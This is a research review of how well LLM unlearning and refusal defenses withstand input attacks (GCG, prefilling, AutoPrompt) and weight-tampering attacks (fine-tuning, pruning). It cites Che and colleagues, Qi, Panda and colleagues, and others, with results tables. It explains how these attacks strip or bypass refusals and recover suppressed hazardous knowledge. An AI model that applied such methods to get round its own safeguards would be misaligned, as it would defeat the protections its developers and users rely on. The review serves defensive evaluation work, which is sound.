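The table shows the best checkpoint from each method. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing on the hazardous questions would give 0.25.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
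| Gradient difference | Predict hazardous text badly | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Scramble activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | The same, under perturbed activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Turn those activations into noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitate a model ignorant of the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
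| Circuit breakers | Reroute activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Withstand simulated fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Block activation directions that carry the knowledge | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Gradient difference, RepNoise, circuit breakers and TAR score almost the same under input attacks, between 0.27 and 0.30. Under tampering, TAR rises only to 0.36, while the other three rise to between 0.65 and 0.67. A developer who ran only the input attacks would have had no reason to expect that difference.

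TAR lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 0.42 but also lowered its general ability by 0.38, so its unlearning score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. The model often had trouble writing fluent text, which is why Che and colleagues call its resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable." Lost fluency can't fully explain that resistance, because gradient difference damaged MT-Bench scores just as badly and tampering still restored nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. TAR itself seems to have slowed fine-tuning, though the later retest with a gradually rising learning rate overcame much of this resistance.

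For the methods that preserved general ability, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. The paper says all these runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. The discrepancy matters little because a single step on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points against six of the eight methods, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

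### What three components can explain

Che and colleagues then asked how much the 11 attacks had in common. They put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of attacks that varies most from model to model, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had nothing in common and varied equally, three components would explain about 27% in a large sample.

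The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. That's possible, but the 89% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, partly because they centered each column but describe no rescaling, so the attacks whose results vary most dominate. If the two biology fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the other nine had one of 4 points, and all 11 were uncorrelated, three components would still explain almost 80% of the variation.

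The results of two attacks can also have a common cause even if the attacks work through different mechanisms. For example, if a prompt raises the accuracy of three checkpoints from one training run by 5, 10 and 20 points, and pruning raises it by 10, 20 and 40, a single component explains all the variation in the gains. The gains rise together because later checkpoints have more suppressed knowledge to recover, but the prompt and the pruning could recover it in entirely different ways. Weighting each model by its unlearning score, as the researchers did, reduces the influence of the earliest checkpoints but doesn't remove this problem.

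The correlations between individual attacks don't depend on scale, and they are more informative. The input attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while the tampering attacks correlated more weakly and variably, both with one another and with the input attacks. The attacks also didn't group neatly by access level. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text behaved much like the input attacks that use no gradients, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers differed from each other more than input attacks differed from activation attacks. Knowing that an attack changes the weights is therefore of little help in predicting which other attacks it resembles.

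### Correlation, caution and prediction

This work makes three claims that are easy to confuse, one of which is that attack success at different access levels correlates. Across the 65 models, embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to work better on the models that were weaker against input attacks. To test this on an unfamiliar attack, co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute ran a private input attack that the rest of the team could not see. The correlations were weaker, and only the success of pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text was still clearly correlated with the private attack's success.

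Another claim is that fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate of what a prompt can do. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60. This isn't logically guaranteed, since a fine-tuning test with plain questions does not include every prompt. It also doesn't require fine-tuning results to correlate with input attack results across models. An attack that restored all the knowledge in every model would be a safe upper estimate for input attacks but wouldn't help tell one model from another.

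In the benchmark, fine-tuning brought back much of the knowledge under every method except TAR. It is reasonable to warn that the knowledge can return if someone may steal the weights or find a much better prompt. But because the result was similar for almost every method, it can't show which defenses will hold against text attacks on a hosted model.

Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict a model's worst result under any input attack from its results under a few known attacks. They held out every model trained with one unlearning method, fitted the regression on the others, and repeated this for each method. With four known attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. If these are ordinary correlations, the predictions explained about 59% and 69% of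 the variation, respectively.

Part of that gain may come from having more sets of attacks to choose from. Che and colleagues compared the best set of four input attacks with the best set of four attacks of any kind. Six input attacks (including the institute's) allow 15 such sets, while all 12 attacks allow 495, and the best of 495 will tend to look better even if the extra attacks add nothing. However, they think the gain is probably an underestimate, because the two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so alike that other input attacks already predict them well. A future jailbreak might not resemble any attack in the test set.

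Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of how well the average input attack would work, as opposed to the most successful one. Their success on WMDP also poorly predicted how models did on a different biology test from the institute. Even where tampering helps predict other attacks, it may not help predict results on other tasks.

### Refusal, and models from other families

Recovering suppressed knowledge is different from getting past a refusal. Che and colleagues' closest test to ordinary jailbreaks used nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the original, versions defended with circuit breakers, LAT and TAR, and one "uncensored" version that complies with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the five input attacks. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but that is less impressive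 with only nine models, because their results can vary in at most eight independent directions.

Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had little refusal left to remove. However, Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, tended to do as well as fine-tuning or better, although its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks. A developer who used the fine-tuning result as an upper estimate could therefore have underestimated an existing text attack.

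All 74 models also descend from one base model, and most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent and that other base models may behave differently. More recent work gives reason to take the concern about other base models seriously. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small chat models from 75 pretraining runs, gave them all the same safety training, and recorded how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

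| What two models share | Correlation of their results, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, in separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining with a different random seed had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than reshuffling the safety training did. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. They tested models of at most one billion parameters and used only text attacks, so they did not measure whether links between access levels change in the same way. Their models also differed less in safety training than the 65 unlearned models, which came from eight quite different methods. Still, a pattern found in models derived from one pretraining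 run could be partly specific to that run.

The strong agreement among input attacks may not hold more widely either. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 text attacks on 10 models with the same judge and found that success rates were extremely uneven, even on newer and stronger models. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a single robustness score would describe it fairly well. A stronger model could have a low average attack success rate and still be highly vulnerable to one or two attacks. The five input attacks in the unlearning experiment were less diverse, since each added one fixed piece of text to a multiple-choice question.

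Another way to look for a link between text-level and weight-level vulnerability is to compare attacks instead of models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts that worked better on an unmodified model also tended to make stronger fine-tuning attacks when included in the training examples. They caution that they had few data points, particularly for prompts that worked well alone. The two measurements also overlap, because the attacker uses the same prompt on the tuned model. The result doesn't show whether a model that resists prompts will resist fine-tuning, because the attacks could rank in the same order on every model even if some models were easier to compromise by fine-tuning than others.

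### Refusal in the opening words

If the levels are linked, there should be some shared weakness behind the link. The best-known candidate comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. For a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$, the probability splits into two factors:

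$$f_\theta(h \mid x) = f_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \cdot f_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. If training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the harmful reply becomes 900 times less likely. But an attacker who supplies the first token gets all of that back.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports signs that safety training in Llama-2 and Gemma mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which it calls shallow safety alignment. On harmful replies, each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Forcing the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with a refusal cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording.

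Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People don't write example replies that start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets to practice recovering from a harmful opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training gradients concentrate on the early tokens, which leaves the later ones undertrained.

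Attacks at several access levels act on the opening tokens of a model's response. Prefilling and GCG both aim for a response that opens by agreeing to the request, and fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the early tokens most. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

### How the remedy fared

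Qi, Panda and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to fix the weakness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests where the reply starts with $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. The loss is

$$-\alpha \log f_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $r$ is the refusal, $x_u$ and $y_u$ are a harmless request and the original model's answer to it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which makes the example an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100. The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against an older model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

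These are the attack success rates before and after. HEx-PHI, like AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | Start of the reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | Start of the reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | How the software picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |
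| GCG, HEx-PHI | Tokens | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | Tokens | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Weights | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on an obedient identity | Weights | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a trigger phrase | Weights | 90.9% | 80.0% |

Recovery training nearly stopped prefilling, the attack used in the training. It helped a good deal against GCG and less against fine-tuning. Even the 10.9-point gain against the trigger phrase is doubtful, because it disappeared when the attacker raised the learning rate gradually (the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time on the original model and 83.6% on the recovery-trained one). Recovery training did better when there was no attacker. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarization task, the original model complied with 23.4% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model with 2.1%.

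These results support the idea that attacks at different access levels exploit a shared weakness, since training at one level improved results at others. Some of the improvement may come from the extra refusals in training, which the comparison model didn't get. The GCG figures could also overstate the defense's robustness, because an agreeing opening is no longer enough after this training and an adaptive attack would aim for a longer stretch of the harmful answer.

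The weaker result against fine-tuning doesn't refute the account either. Someone who can change the weights can also train away the deeper refusals. To test the role of the opening more directly, Qi, Panda and colleagues left the model alone and changed the fine-tuning. They multiplied the update for token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{f_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{f_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

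where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly each token is held. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token 2.7 times as likely as it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, further updates shrink to about 24% of their normal size, while with $\beta_t = 0.1$ they stay at 95%.

Tightly constraining only the first five tokens during fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks that train on harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. Loosely constraining every token left it at 86.2%. Tightly constraining every token lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then failed to learn a math task, scoring 2.1%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter a lot in these attacks. The defense also needed learning-rate warmup, without which the obedient-identity attack still succeeded 69.6% of the time. Only a provider that runs the fine-tuning can impose these constraints.

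### Later tests of deeper refusals

The training examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer prefills, of up to 2,500 tokens. With 500 tokens, a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests on four benchmarks, compared with 0.0% to 1.3% for the original model. They conclude that the training only makes the model fail at a greater depth. The results could also be read as real generalization, since the model refused about half the requests at five times the trained depth. Either way, an attacker who controls the start of the reply would still succeed often. The test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed replies that became harmless without one.

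Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that the models' activations contained the information needed to refuse, even while the models continued a harmful reply. Partway through a reply, they inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, then read the activations there with a simple classifier. In validation, the classifier distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy.

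Other evidence links the depth of safety alignment to robustness against prefilling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that made models more robust to prefilling and suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that recovery examples are less effective against attacks absent from training. They developed DeepRefusal to go beyond such examples, but they leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope. The later work therefore mostly extends the remedy to neighboring levels of access, and gives little reason to expect that it protects against attacks that modify the weights.

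### Different damage from different fine-tuning

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *No Two Devils Alike* that fine-tuning attacks don't all change a model in the same way, which complicates the explanation that they share a weakness in the opening words of a response. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either 10 harmful answers or 10 examples that gave it an obedient new identity. Both attacks raised its average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, so the two resulting models looked equally harmful from their outputs.

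Leong and colleagues divided refusal into three stages: recognizing that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal without switching to a harmful answer. They checked each stage for damage.

Recognition was tested with probes trained on the original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied to the attacked models. In the original model, the difference was clear from about layer 14 onward. Fine-tuning on harmful answers left it intact in the middle layers but weakened it sharply after layer 19. The identity attack barely affected it, so the probes could still identify harmful requests through the final layers even though the model answered them.

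Both attacks made refusal words less likely as the first token and agreeing words more likely, which fits the shallow account. But harmful answers lowered the scores of refusal words by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for the identity attack, and did so partly through layers that the identity attack hardly changed.

A weakness confined to the opening words does not easily explain the completion results. When the researchers started the attacked models' replies with the first words of a refusal, the models often still went on to give unsafe content. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, they produced about half as many unsafe replies as they did with none, and the identity attack did more damage in this test than fine-tuning on harmful answers. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, had continued a short refusal much more reliably. These fine-tuning attacks must have done more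 than remove the opening words of a refusal, because restoring those words did not undo the attacks.

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Forcing responses to open with a refusal cut an identity attack's success rate from 73% to 5%, but fine-tuning on harmful answers still succeeded 78% of the time. The studies used different models, judges and amounts of training data, any of which could explain why the forced opening worked against the identity attack in only one of them. In both studies, the forced opening was not enough once a model had trained on harmful answers.

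Leong and colleagues studied two weight-level attacks on one model, so they did not compare mechanisms across access levels. Their findings don't contradict the correlations in the unlearning experiment, since models can be vulnerable to two attacks for different reasons. But the findings make it risky to rely on those correlations after changing the defense. For example, a developer who repaired the recognition stage might stop one of these attacks without affecting the other, and a correlation that held across older models would then no longer hold for the new one.

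The lack of a single mechanism also makes it hard to choose a test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how to choose modifications for estimating worst-case risk as an unsolved problem. Besides fine-tuning, it lists pruning, merging models, and quantization (storing the weights less precisely) as changes that can weaken safeguards. Testing every combination would take too much computation. The technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests.
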